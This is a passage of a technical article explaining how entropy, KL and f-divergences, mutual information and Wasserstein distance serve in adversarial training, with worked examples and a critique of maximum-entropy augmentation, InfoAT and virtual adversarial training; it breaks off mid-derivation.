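# Information measures other than Shannon entropy for adversarial training, and why some are easier to estimate

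## Adversarial training and the quantities it has to compute

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model on inputs that an algorithm has altered to increase the model's error as much as possible. It is used because models that do well on clean data can fail after changes that would not mislead a person. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network that read 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly, but its accuracy fell to 6.4% when a single-step attack altered the images.

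Every version of adversarial training needs a number that measures harm, and some versions also need one that limits how far the data may change. Many of these numbers come from information measures, which describe how uncertain a probability distribution is or how much two distributions differ. The usual choices are Shannon entropy and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which take very little computation when a model outputs a list of class probabilities. When the output is a number, such as a price or a dose, the same measures can become constant or infinite, or require far more data than is available. Other measures avoid some of these problems but usually introduce different ones.

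### The min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training puts a maximization inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct output, $f_\theta$ the model and $L$ the loss. The adversarial perturbation $\delta$ may be no larger than $\varepsilon$. The expression after the "max" is the adversary's objective, which in this basic form is the loss. Problems of this kind go back to Abraham Wald's statistical work of the 1930s and 1940s. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves et al., 2026) still describes adversarial training as the most widely used route to robustness.

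For a neural network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly. The standard substitute is projected gradient descent (which, despite the name, here climbs the loss):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big).$$

Each inner step moves every coordinate of the input by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ pulls the result back inside the allowed region. The algorithm then treats the altered input as ordinary training data and takes one gradient step on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is found exactly. Neither condition holds for the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they took seven inner steps for each weight update. The trained network correctly classified 87.3%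 of clean images and 45.8% of images altered by a 20-step attack.

So the training loop has to differentiate the adversary's objective seven times before each weight update, and a measure that is a bit slow to compute makes training very slow. The search can also fail to find an adversarial example that exists. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the procedure as an approximation whose quality depends on the strength of the attack and the number of random restarts, and warns that one failed attack is no evidence of robustness.

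A small regression problem shows one full step of adversarial training. Suppose a linear model has weights $\beta=(3,4)$, the input is $x=(1,1)$ and the correct output is 6. The model predicts 7, for a squared error of 1. The gradient of that error with respect to the input is $(6,8)$, so the change of length 0.1 that increases the error most is $(0.06,\,0.08)$. It raises the prediction to 7.5 and the error to 2.25. At the altered input, the gradient with respect to $\beta$ is $(3.18,\,3.24)$. A gradient descent step with learning rate 0.01 changes the weights to about $(2.97,\,3.97)$ and reduces the error there to 2.05.

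For linear models the search is in fact unnecessary. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, write the inner maximum as

$$\big(|y-x^\top\beta| + \varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\big)^2,$$

where $\|\beta\|_*$ is the dual norm, a measure of the size of the weights that matches the way $\varepsilon$ limits the perturbation. If $\varepsilon$ limits the ordinary length of $\delta$, the dual norm is the ordinary length of $\beta$, which is 5 here, and the formula returns the same 2.25. If $\varepsilon$ limits each coordinate separately, the dual norm is $3+4=7$ and the error reaches 2.89.

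### What the model predicts

This example uses squared error, so it doesn't need probabilities. We need them when we define harm as a change in the model's prediction, including its uncertainty. The predictive distribution is the probability distribution over outputs that a model gives for one input. A classifier produces it with the softmax function, which turns a score $z_k$ for each class into a probability $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. For two classes, scores of 2.2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.1.

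Regression networks usually output one number and nothing about its reliability. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, had the last layer output two numbers instead, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and read them as a Gaussian. Their loss is the negative log-likelihood,

$$\frac{\log\sigma^2(x)}{2}+\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}+\text{constant},$$

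so the model pays for being wrong and pays more for being confidently wrong. They used the same one-step adversarial perturbation for regression as for classification, with the step set to 1% of the range of each input variable.

One can read a point estimate as a distribution with all its mass on a single number, or as a Gaussian with a chosen variance. Squared error is compatible with either reading, but several of the measures below give very different values for the two.

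### The measures and their formulas

Suppose a perturbation moves a classifier's prediction from $P=(0.9,\,0.1)$ to $Q=(0.6,\,0.4)$, and moves the regression model's prediction from 7 to 7.5, as above. Logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat.

Shannon entropy is the expected negative log-probability of a discrete variable:

$$H(P) = -\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

It is 0.33 for $P$ and 0.67 for $Q$, close to the two-class maximum of $\log 2\approx 0.69$. (Maximum-entropy augmentation, a variant of adversarial training, takes this number as the adversary's objective.)

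Differential entropy replaces the sum in Shannon entropy with an integral over a density, $h(p)=-\int p(y)\log p(y)\,dy$. For a Gaussian it equals $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\sigma^2)$. A Gaussian prediction with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres has a differential entropy of −0.88, but the same prediction expressed in millimetres has a differential entropy of 6.02. Shannon entropy is never negative and does not depend on units, so intuitions from the discrete case are unreliable for differential entropy.

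The KL divergence is the expected log-ratio of two distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The KL divergence is 0.23 here, and 0.31 with $P$ and $Q$ swapped. It is infinite whenever $Q$ assigns zero probability to an outcome that is possible under $P$. For densities, an integral replaces the sum, and the divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance is $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The move from 7 to 7.5 therefore gives a divergence of 0.125 if $\sigma=1$ and 12.5 if $\sigma=0.1$. If the predictions are single points with no spread, the divergence is infinite.

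An f-divergence generalizes this by averaging a convex function $f$, with $f(1)=0$, of the ratio between the distributions:

$$D_f(P\|Q)=\sum_k q_k\, f\!\left(\frac{p_k}{q_k}\right).$$

Setting $f(t)=t\log t$ gives KL, and setting $f(t)=|t-1|/2$ gives the total variation distance, which is 0.3 in the example. Because an f-divergence compares two distributions only through their ratio, two different point predictions have the same f-divergence whether they are 0.5 or 500 apart.

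Mutual information is the KL divergence between a joint distribution and the product of its marginals:

$$I(X;Y)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x,y)\,\|\,p(x)p(y)\big).$$

It is zero exactly when the variables are independent. For two fair coins that agree 90% of the time it is 0.37 nats.

The Wasserstein distance comes from a different tradition, the problem of moving a pile of sand into a ditch with the least work, which Gaspard Monge posed in 1781. It is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other:

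$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\int\|x-y\|^p\,d\pi(x,y)\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all plans for moving the mass. The exponent $p=1$ gives the plain average. Between point predictions at 7 and 7.5 the distance is 0.5, in the units of the output. Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, count it among the measure's main advantages that it stays finite and informative between a finite sample and a continuous distribution, where KL does not. The price is that someone has to say how far apart two outputs are. For numbers that is obvious, for class labels less so.

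### What makes a measure easy to estimate

"Easy to estimate" can refer to several properties that do not always go together. The best case is a closed form, a formula that computes the measure directly from the model's outputs. Without one, estimating the measure requires samples, anywhere from a few to more than are available.

The kind of estimation error also matters for training. An estimator has high variance if its estimates vary widely from one sample to the next, and it is biased if they are wrong on average. Stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all neural networks, tolerates variance fairly well because the noise in successive steps tends to cancel, but bias can push many steps in the same wrong direction.

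Finally, the measure needs usable gradients, which some accurate estimators lack. The adversary uses the gradient with respect to the input, and the weight update uses the gradient with respect to the weights.

How much each of these matters depends on where the measure enters the training, and there are three such places.

### Comparing predictions at one input

The least demanding use compares the model's prediction at $x$ with its prediction at $x+\delta$. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, penalize the largest KL divergence between the two within a small ball, without looking at the label. Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, put a similar term next to the ordinary loss:

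$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(y|x+\delta)\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x)\big).$$

Computing the penalty itself does not require sampling from the data distribution. Two passes through the network produce both distributions, and the divergence between them has a closed form for softmax or Gaussian outputs. In linear regression with a fixed variance, the maximum divergence also has a closed form, which Miyato and colleagues give as $\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|^2/2\sigma^2$. With weights $(3,4)$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$, this is 0.125, the KL divergence when the predicted mean moves from 7 to 7.5.

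At $\delta=0$ the two predictions coincide, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Gradient ascent from the clean input would never move, so Miyato and colleagues start from a small random displacement instead.

For regression, one can bound the effect of ignoring the label. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) compares an adversary that knows the observed output with one that does not. Under absolute error, the worst-case error against the observed output exceeds the worst-case error against the true regression function by at most the average size of the noise.

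Researchers agree less on what to compare when a model predicts numbers than when it predicts classes. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (2021) defines robustness in regression by the change in the predicted mean and leaves out the variance. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) treats attacks on a point prediction separately from attacks on the whole predictive distribution, which are much harder to compute. The models in that paper are Bayesian, so they average predictions over many plausible settings of the weights, and the KL divergence between the averaged prediction and another distribution generally has no closed form.

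Sampling the weights does not quite solve this, because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. Suppose two equally plausible settings of the weights give an output densities of 0.1 and 0.3. The true density is 0.2, and its logarithm is −1.61. The logarithm of the density from one randomly drawn setting averages −1.75. Averaging the densities from two draws before taking the logarithm improves this to −1.68. Using more draws in each estimate shrinks the bias further, but averaging repeated two-draw estimates does not remove it. Estimates of the gradient are also biased, because the gradient is a ratio of two averages.

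Arce and colleagues correct it with multilevel Monte Carlo. The algorithm picks a sample size at random, computes how much the estimate changes when the sample grows to that size from the next smaller one, and divides the change by the probability of picking that size. On average, these corrections add up to the exact gradient, but the method requires extra computation.

### Measuring dependence across the data

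Other methods require measuring how strongly two variables depend on each other over the whole dataset. The best known is the information bottleneck, which trains an internal representation to keep information about the target while discarding information about the input. It measures this dependence with mutual information, which has to be estimated from samples because the joint distribution is unknown.

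*Information-Theoretic Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Sanchez Giraldo and Principe, 2021) surveys the ways around this, each of which has a drawback. Estimating the densities and plugging them into the formula works poorly in high dimensions. Estimators that use distances between neighbouring points can be fast and accurate, but they are not differentiable, so they cannot be used for gradient-based training. Lower bounds computed by a neural network are differentiable, but a high-confidence lower bound needs a number of samples exponential in the mutual information. If that number were exactly *e* raised to the mutual information in nats, 5 nats would require about 150 samples and 20 nats nearly half a billion.

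Terzi and colleagues point out that the mutual information between a network's input and its representation is infinite if the mapping between them is invertible. If an estimator returns a moderate value for such a network, that value reflects the estimator's limits or noise added to make the mutual information finite.

### Limiting how far the data may shift

In distributionally robust optimization the measure moves from the objective into the constraint. The adversary no longer perturbs one input at a time but picks a whole data distribution $Q$ within a distance $\rho$ of the observed one, $P$:

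$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

*On adversarial robustness and the use of Wasserstein ascent-descent dynamics* (2023) places ordinary adversarial training under this heading too. The choice of $D$ determines what the adversary can do. If $D$ is the KL divergence, $Q$ can only reweight the observed examples, since any mass on a new point makes the divergence infinite. With a Wasserstein limit, the adversary can move the examples.

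Searching over all distributions looks hopeless, and in practice researchers solve an equivalent dual problem. For a Wasserstein limit, with $c(x,x')$ the cost of moving an input from $x$ to $x'$, the inner maximum becomes

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\Big\{\lambda\rho+\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\max_{x'}\;L(f_\theta(x'),y)-\lambda\,c(x,x')\Big]\Big\}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving an input, and the search again handles one input at a time, so gradient ascent applies. This avoids estimating the distance between $Q$ and $P$.

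The choice of $\rho$ also depends on the sample size $n$. For the allowed region to contain the true distribution, $\rho$ has to be at least the distance between that distribution and the sample. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) shows that for $d$-dimensional data this distance shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$. In ten dimensions, halving it takes about a thousand times as much data.

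Here too, a measure with a closed form can require too much computation for training. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) divides the data into groups and lets the adversary reweight them, with a penalty $\eta$ on the squared distance from equal weights. An exact formula gives the worst-case weights by adding each group's loss, divided by $\eta$, to its equal share, then projecting the result onto weights that sum to one. For example, two groups with losses of 1 and 2 and $\eta=5$ get weights of 0.4 and 0.6. But the formula needs the current loss of every group, which requires a full pass over the dataset for each update, and the paper rejects this as far too much computation for stochastic training.

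## Shannon entropy as the adversary's objective, and why it stops at regression

An adversary can raise the loss to find inputs on which the model is wrong. It can also search for inputs on which the model is unsure, and Shannon entropy measures this uncertainty directly when the output is a class. *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) combines the two aims. The goal was to train an image classifier on one kind of picture, such as handwritten digits, and have it work on other kinds, such as photographed house numbers. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues had tried this in 2018 by training on copies of the images perturbed to raise the loss. Zhao and colleagues thought that the loss alone left the copies too similar to the originals, so they added an entropy term to the adversary's objective.

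### From the information bottleneck to entropy

The derivation starts from the information bottleneck. Let $Z$ be the network's internal representation of an input $X$, and let $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ be the cross-entropy loss, the negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct class. The training problem is

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_P\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P[L_{\mathrm{CE}}]+\beta\,I(X;Z)-\gamma\,D(P,P_0)\Big\}.$$

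Training chooses weights that make this quantity small, while the adversary picks a data distribution $P$ that makes it large. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much the information and the distance from the original data $P_0$ count. $D$ is a Wasserstein distance between representations rather than between pixels, with an infinite transport cost for moving an example to a different label. The term $I(X;Z)$ is included because of an unproven intuition that if the network cannot compress a perturbed image, the image is probably unlike the training images.

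Computing $I(X;Z)$ for a large network is nearly impossible, so Zhao and colleagues used two substitutes. For the weight updates they used weight decay, which penalizes the squared size of the weights. Weight decay doesn't depend on the image and gives the adversary no gradient, so they needed the second substitute for the search over images.

They took it from the predicted label $\hat Y$. The network computes $Z$ from $X$ and $\hat Y$ from $Z$, and processing $Z$ cannot add information about $X$. So $I(X;Z)$ is never smaller than $I(X;\hat Y)$, which is the difference between two entropies:

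$$I(X;\hat Y)=H(\hat Y)-H(\hat Y|X).$$

The term $H(\hat Y|X)$ is the uncertainty about the predicted label once we know the input. A deterministic classifier always gives the same image the same label, so this term is zero. This leaves $H(\hat Y)$, the entropy of the predicted labels over the whole dataset, as a lower bound on $I(X;Z)$. A classifier that predicts each of ten classes equally often has $H(\hat Y)=\log 10\approx 2.30$, however confident it is about any single image.

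One more replacement gives the adversary something it can compute for one image at a time:

$$H(\hat Y)\approx\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N h(x_i),$$

where $h(x)$ is the Shannon entropy of the softmax probabilities for image $x$. The paper appeals to Jensen's inequality, which implies that the entropy of an averaged distribution is at least the average of the separate entropies. Each step of the search then changes the image by

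$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\nabla_x\Big\{L_{\mathrm{CE}}(x,y)+\beta\,h(x)-\gamma\,c(x,x_0)\Big\},$$

where $x_0$ is the original image, $c$ is the squared distance between the two representations and $\eta$ is the step size. The entropy takes one extra line of code. In the digit experiments the algorithm ran 100 weight updates, then a 15-step search from each training image, and then added the perturbed images to the training set under their original labels. It went through this cycle three times before the final stretch of training.

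A two-class calculation shows how the entropy term changes where the search ends. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct class, and suppose the search can change the class scores freely, with no distance penalty. The cross-entropy loss pushes $p$ towards 0, a confident mistake, while the entropy pushes it towards ½ from either side. With $\beta=10$, the value in the digit experiments, the two gradients cancel at $p\approx 0.44$. A search that starts from a correctly classified image therefore stops just past the decision boundary, and adds ambiguous images to the training set instead of confidently misclassified ones.

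### Results on shifted and corrupted images

Zhao and colleagues compared ordinary training with training against the loss-only adversary and against their own adversary. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the digits, they trained on 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and averaged the results of ten runs. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain small photographs with fifteen kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, and those rows average the results over four network architectures.

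| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversary raises loss | Adversary raises loss and entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 32.0 | 35.7 | 42.0 |
| MNIST-M (digits on photographs) | 56.0 | 58.7 | 64.0 |
| SYN (synthetic digits) | 43.9 | 47.2 | 49.8 |
| USPS (handwritten postal digits) | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 71.0 | 75.1 | 80.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 44.4 | 48.6 | 52.3 |

The slight loss on USPS is within the variation between runs. USPS digits look much like MNIST digits, so training for a large shift can't help much there. On the corrupted photographs, accuracy improved most over ordinary training for noise and glass blur, by about 25 percentage points, and dropped a little for fog, brightness and contrast.

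These were the best results in the paper's 2020 comparison, which excluded AugMix, a competing augmentation method, because it relies on a predefined set of image corruptions. On PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, average accuracy rose from 69.9% to 72.2%, but Zhao and colleagues set the entropy weight $\beta$ to 1 when the test images were art or photographs and to 100 when they were cartoons or sketches. *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization* (2025) still criticized adversarial augmentation in general for often producing only localized changes, the weakness that the entropy term was meant to fix.

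### The term that the derivation set to zero

The accuracy gains are real, but the derivation has a gap because $\hat Y$ changes meaning halfway through.

Suppose first that $\hat Y$ is the class with the highest probability. Then $H(\hat Y|X)$ is zero, as the chain requires, but $H(\hat Y)$ changes only when some image switches class. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) showed that information-bottleneck objectives on finite data are piecewise constant for this reason, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere.

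If $\hat Y$ is instead a class drawn at random with the softmax probabilities, gradient-based training becomes possible, as Amjad and Geiger point out. But the label is then no longer a deterministic function of the image, so $H(\hat Y|X)$ equals the average softmax entropy instead of zero. The adversary maximizes this term, which the chain had set to zero and which enters the mutual information with a minus sign.

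A dataset with two equally likely inputs and two classes is enough to show the effect. The following calculation follows directly from the definitions, though it does not appear in the paper.

| Outputs for the two inputs | $H(\hat Y)$ | Average softmax entropy | $I(X;\hat Y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
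| (½, ½) and (½, ½) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

If the outputs for the two inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the label identifies the input and carries $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats of information, but the average entropy is zero. If both outputs are (½, ½), the label carries no information and the average entropy is at its maximum. The network could even give both inputs the same representation in that case, so $I(X;Z)$ would be zero while the average entropy, its supposed lower bound, would be 0.69.

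Zhao and colleagues also consider nearly deterministic classifiers. They prove that if the joint distribution of inputs and labels is within $\varepsilon$ of a deterministic one, then $H(\hat Y|X)$ is at most $-\varepsilon\log(\varepsilon/K^3)$, where $K$ is the number of classes. This bound is weak at ordinary levels of confidence. For a ten-class model that gives its top class 95% probability on every image, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the bound is 0.92 nats, 40% of the maximum. The adversary also makes the assumption less accurate, since raising the softmax entropy makes the model less deterministic.

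Another problem is that a small perturbation usually cannot raise $I(X;Z)$. For a finite dataset of $N$ images, $I(X;Z)$ is already at its maximum of $\log N$ as long as no two images share a representation. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this is 10.8 nats. For continuous inputs, Amjad and Geiger proved that $I(X;Z)$ is infinite for almost every choice of weights when the network uses common activation functions such as the sigmoid or tanh. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) repeats both results as the current understanding.

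The entropy term can be justified without the information bottleneck. Zhao and colleagues also describe it as the current model's predictive uncertainty, and training on images that confuse the model is a reasonable aim. Their version that averages the entropy over several networks drawn from a Bayesian posterior reached 42.6% on SVHN and recovered the accuracy lost on USPS, with 81.0%. Entropy is also easy for an adversary to raise. In a later experiment on Bayesian digit classifiers, Arce and colleagues used perturbations of length 0.5 to raise it so far that the model's uncertainty barely distinguished digits from letters. They found lowering it harder. The accuracy gains are therefore good evidence for training on ambiguous images, but they provide very little evidence about compression.

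### How accurate the entropy estimate is

Zhao and colleagues also bound the error of estimating the entropy from $N$ images. With $K$ classes, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate of $H(\hat Y)$ is off by no more than

$$K\log N\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}+\frac{K-1}{N}.$$

The bound does not depend on image size, which is an advantage over estimating $I(X;Z)$. It grows with the number of classes, which the paper assumes is small. With $N=50{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 0.66 nats for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, where the maximum entropy is 2.30 nats. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 it is about 6.6 nats, which guarantees nothing because the entropy cannot exceed $\log 100\approx4.6$ nats. Reducing the CIFAR-100 bound to 0.66 nats would take about 11 million images. In the digit experiments, with 10,000 images, the bound is 1.25 nats.

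These figures describe a worst case, and the actual error is probably much smaller. The bound covers $H(\hat Y)$, the entropy of the pooled predictions, but the algorithm maximizes the average softmax entropy. For a fixed network and fresh images, that average is much easier to estimate, because it is a mean of numbers between 0 and $\log K$. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for such means, puts its error below 0.03 nats even with 100 classes. The adversary doesn't need an estimate at all, since the gradient for one image uses only that image's softmax output, so the method needs little computation.

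### The same substitution in InfoAT

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *InfoAT*, replaced mutual information with entropy for a different purpose. They wanted adversarial training to concentrate on the images that are easiest to attack, and they argued that these are the images about which the representation retains the most information. To measure this for a single image they used the same chain of inequalities, again with the conditional entropy set to zero, and arrived at the softmax entropy of the unperturbed image. Their adversary maximizes

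$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(x',y)+\lambda\,H(p(x))\,\|p(x')-p(x)\|^2,$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $x'$ the perturbed one and $p(\cdot)$ the vector of class probabilities.

$H(p(x))$ depends only on the clean image, so it stays constant during the search and has no gradient of its own. It only gives more weight to the distance between the two predictions on images the model is uncertain about. The weight update does include a gradient from entropy, through a separate term that rewards high entropy on perturbed images. InfoAT therefore trains the model to be less certain under attack, whereas in maximum-entropy augmentation the adversary creates the uncertainty and the model learns to remove it.

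On CIFAR-10, InfoAT classified 58.0% of images correctly under a 20-step attack, compared with 51.5% for standard adversarial training and 56.0% for MART, the best competitor in that test. Under AutoAttack, a much stronger combination of attacks, InfoAT scored 49.7%, standard adversarial training 47.3% and the best competitor 49.6%, so InfoAT's lead over the best competitor fell from 2.0 percentage points to 0.1.

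One of the paper's comparisons isolates the entropy weight. MART weights each image by one minus the probability of its correct class, and Xu and colleagues swapped in their entropy weight. Accuracy under AutoAttack went from 48.45% to 48.50% on CIFAR-10, from 26.67% to 26.50% on CIFAR-100 and from 49.25% to 50.15% on SVHN. Entropy appears to be about as good a weight as a much simpler one. (It also did slightly better than a neural estimate of the mutual information it replaces.)

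### What goes wrong when the output is a number

Zhao and colleagues' method does not apply directly to regression, where the entropy bound is hard to compute, and they call this a major limitation. They suggest trying other measures of information, such as the Wasserstein dependency measure. However, computing the bound is not the only difficulty with regression.

A label with $K$ possible classes can carry at most $\log K$ nats about the input. A real-valued output has unlimited digits, and each further digit can narrow down the input a little more, so the information it carries can be infinite. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) explains this result through differential entropy. For a known input, a deterministic output has no spread, so its conditional differential entropy is minus infinity and the mutual information is infinite.

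*GILBO* (2018) gives one exception, a function that returns only the sign of its input and so carries one bit. The paper also calculates that, because computers store numbers with limited precision, a 32-bit number between −1 and 1 can carry at most 26 bits about the original value. But that figure depends on the number format and not on the model, so maximizing it would be pointless.

#### A Gaussian with fixed variance

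Reading the output as the mean of a Gaussian avoids the infinity, but the entropy of a Gaussian, $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, does not depend on the mean. With $\sigma$ fixed at 1, the entropy is 1.42 nats whether the model predicts 7 or a perturbation moves the prediction to 700. Its gradient with respect to the input is zero, so the term $\beta h$ has no effect and the method reduces to the loss-only adversary. This is the usual case, because most regression models do not explicitly model the variance in training, as *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023) observes.

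The mutual information between input and noisy output is not constant, however. If the predicted means are themselves normally distributed over the dataset with standard deviation $s$, then

$$I(X;\hat Y)=h(\hat Y)-h(\hat Y|X)=\tfrac12\log\!\Big(1+\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

With $\sigma=1$, it rises from 0.35 nats at $s=1$ to 0.80 at $s=2$. The whole increase comes from $h(\hat Y)$, the entropy of the predictions pooled over the dataset, which the softmax average replaced. That replacement gave the adversary a different but usable objective in classification, but in regression it leaves only a constant. Restoring the pooled entropy would require estimating a density from the predictions for many inputs at once.

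Bayesian models are a partial exception because their predictive variance includes disagreement between plausible weight settings, and this disagreement depends on the input. Arce and colleagues tested how far an adversary can exploit this disagreement in a linear regression with two inputs and known noise. They expected little effect with a large training set, since most of the variance would then be noise that no perturbation can alter. So they cut the data to ten observations and searched for a perturbation that would quadruple the variance without changing the mean. For a point among the training data, a perturbation of length 1, or one standard deviation of the inputs, was not enough. The adversary would have had to move the input far outside the region the data cover.

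#### Entropy depends on the scale

Changing the units of an output multiplies it by a constant $a$. This adds $\log|a|$ to its differential entropy, a property listed in *Measuring the Complexity of Continuous Distributions* (2015). The added constant doesn't change the gradient, so the entropy term on its own would push the input in the same direction. But the balance between the entropy term and the loss can change. If the loss is squared error, switching from dollars to thousands of dollars divides the loss by a million and leaves the entropy gradient unchanged, so the same $\beta$ gives the entropy term a million times as much weight relative to the loss.

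Nonlinear changes of scale do more damage. Suppose a model predicts the logarithm of a house price as a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and fixed $\sigma$. The entropy of the log-price is constant. The entropy of the price itself, under exactly the same model, is

$$\mu+\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\sigma^2),$$

so doubling the typical predicted price adds 0.69 nats. On the logarithmic scale the entropy gives the adversary no direction at all, and on the dollar scale it directs the adversary to make houses look expensive. Nothing about the model's uncertainty has changed. According to *Extropy* (2011), Shannon himself noted that the continuous measure has meaning only relative to a coordinate system. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) goes further and denies that differential entropy is a meaningful measure of information by itself, although differences between two such entropies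 still give mutual information.

#### A variance that the model learns

The remaining option is to let the network output a variance as well as a mean, as in the deep ensembles of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. The entropy then has a gradient, but all of it comes from the predicted standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. The adversary gains 0.69 nats by finding a nearby input at which $\sigma(x)$ is twice as large, even if the predicted mean does not change. With a two-class classifier, by contrast, the adversary can maximize the entropy only by moving the probabilities to (½, ½), which puts the input on the decision boundary.

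Entropy in regression also has no maximum. Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2025), in *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression*, point out that an unbounded output has no natural "uninformative" distribution comparable to the uniform distribution over classes. (Splitting the target into bins would supply one, but the entropy would then ignore how far apart the bins are.) They also require a measure of uncertainty to be non-negative, and show that entropy-based uncertainty falls below zero for an ensemble on a simple synthetic problem. Variance, the usual alternative in regression, cannot be negative, but it also has no upper limit, and an adversary can raise it through $\sigma(x)$ in the same way.

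The weight update that follows may make the model worse. Suppose the correct output is 6, the model predicts 7, and the perturbation has raised $\sigma$ from 1 to 2. The error of 1 is now smaller than $\sigma$, so a gradient step on the negative log-likelihood lowers $\sigma$ at the perturbed input. That helps if $\sigma$ was needlessly large there, but if the perturbation has moved the input away from the training data, the wide spread was appropriate and the update trains the model to be overconfident.

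## f-divergences between class predictions

An f-divergence compares two predictions, so an adversary that raises it looks for a small perturbation that changes the model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Raising entropy, which depends on a single prediction, instead leads the adversary to inputs where the model's prediction is uncertain. For a classifier, the divergence has a closed form, so the hard part is finding the perturbation that maximizes it.

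### How virtual adversarial training finds its perturbation

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) penalizes the largest change in the prediction within a small ball around each input. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, give the algorithm in full. They minimize

$$\ell(\theta)+\alpha\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(y|x_i)\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x_i+\delta)\big).$$

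Here $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood of the labelled examples, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. The sum covers both labelled and unlabelled inputs. The update treats the current weights $\hat\theta$ as constants, so the clean prediction serves as a target, a "virtual" label that replaces the unknown real one.

Write $D(\delta)$ for the divergence at one input. Both the divergence and its gradient are zero at $\delta=0$, so the leading term is quadratic:

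$$D(\delta)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the perturbation. Within the ball, this expression is largest when $\delta$ points along the dominant eigenvector of $H$, the direction of greatest curvature. The maximum is $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue.

Computing eigenvectors directly takes operations that grow with the cube of the input size, or about 29 billion for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values. Power iteration needs much less computation. It starts from a random direction $d$ and replaces it with $Hd$, rescaled to length one. Suppose $H$ has eigenvalues 9 and 1 along the two coordinate axes, and $d=(0.6,\,0.8)$. Then $Hd=(5.4,\,0.8)$, which rescales to about $(0.99,\,0.15)$. After this one step, the curvature in the new direction is 98% of the maximum.

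The algorithm does not need $H$ itself either, because a finite difference gives the product:

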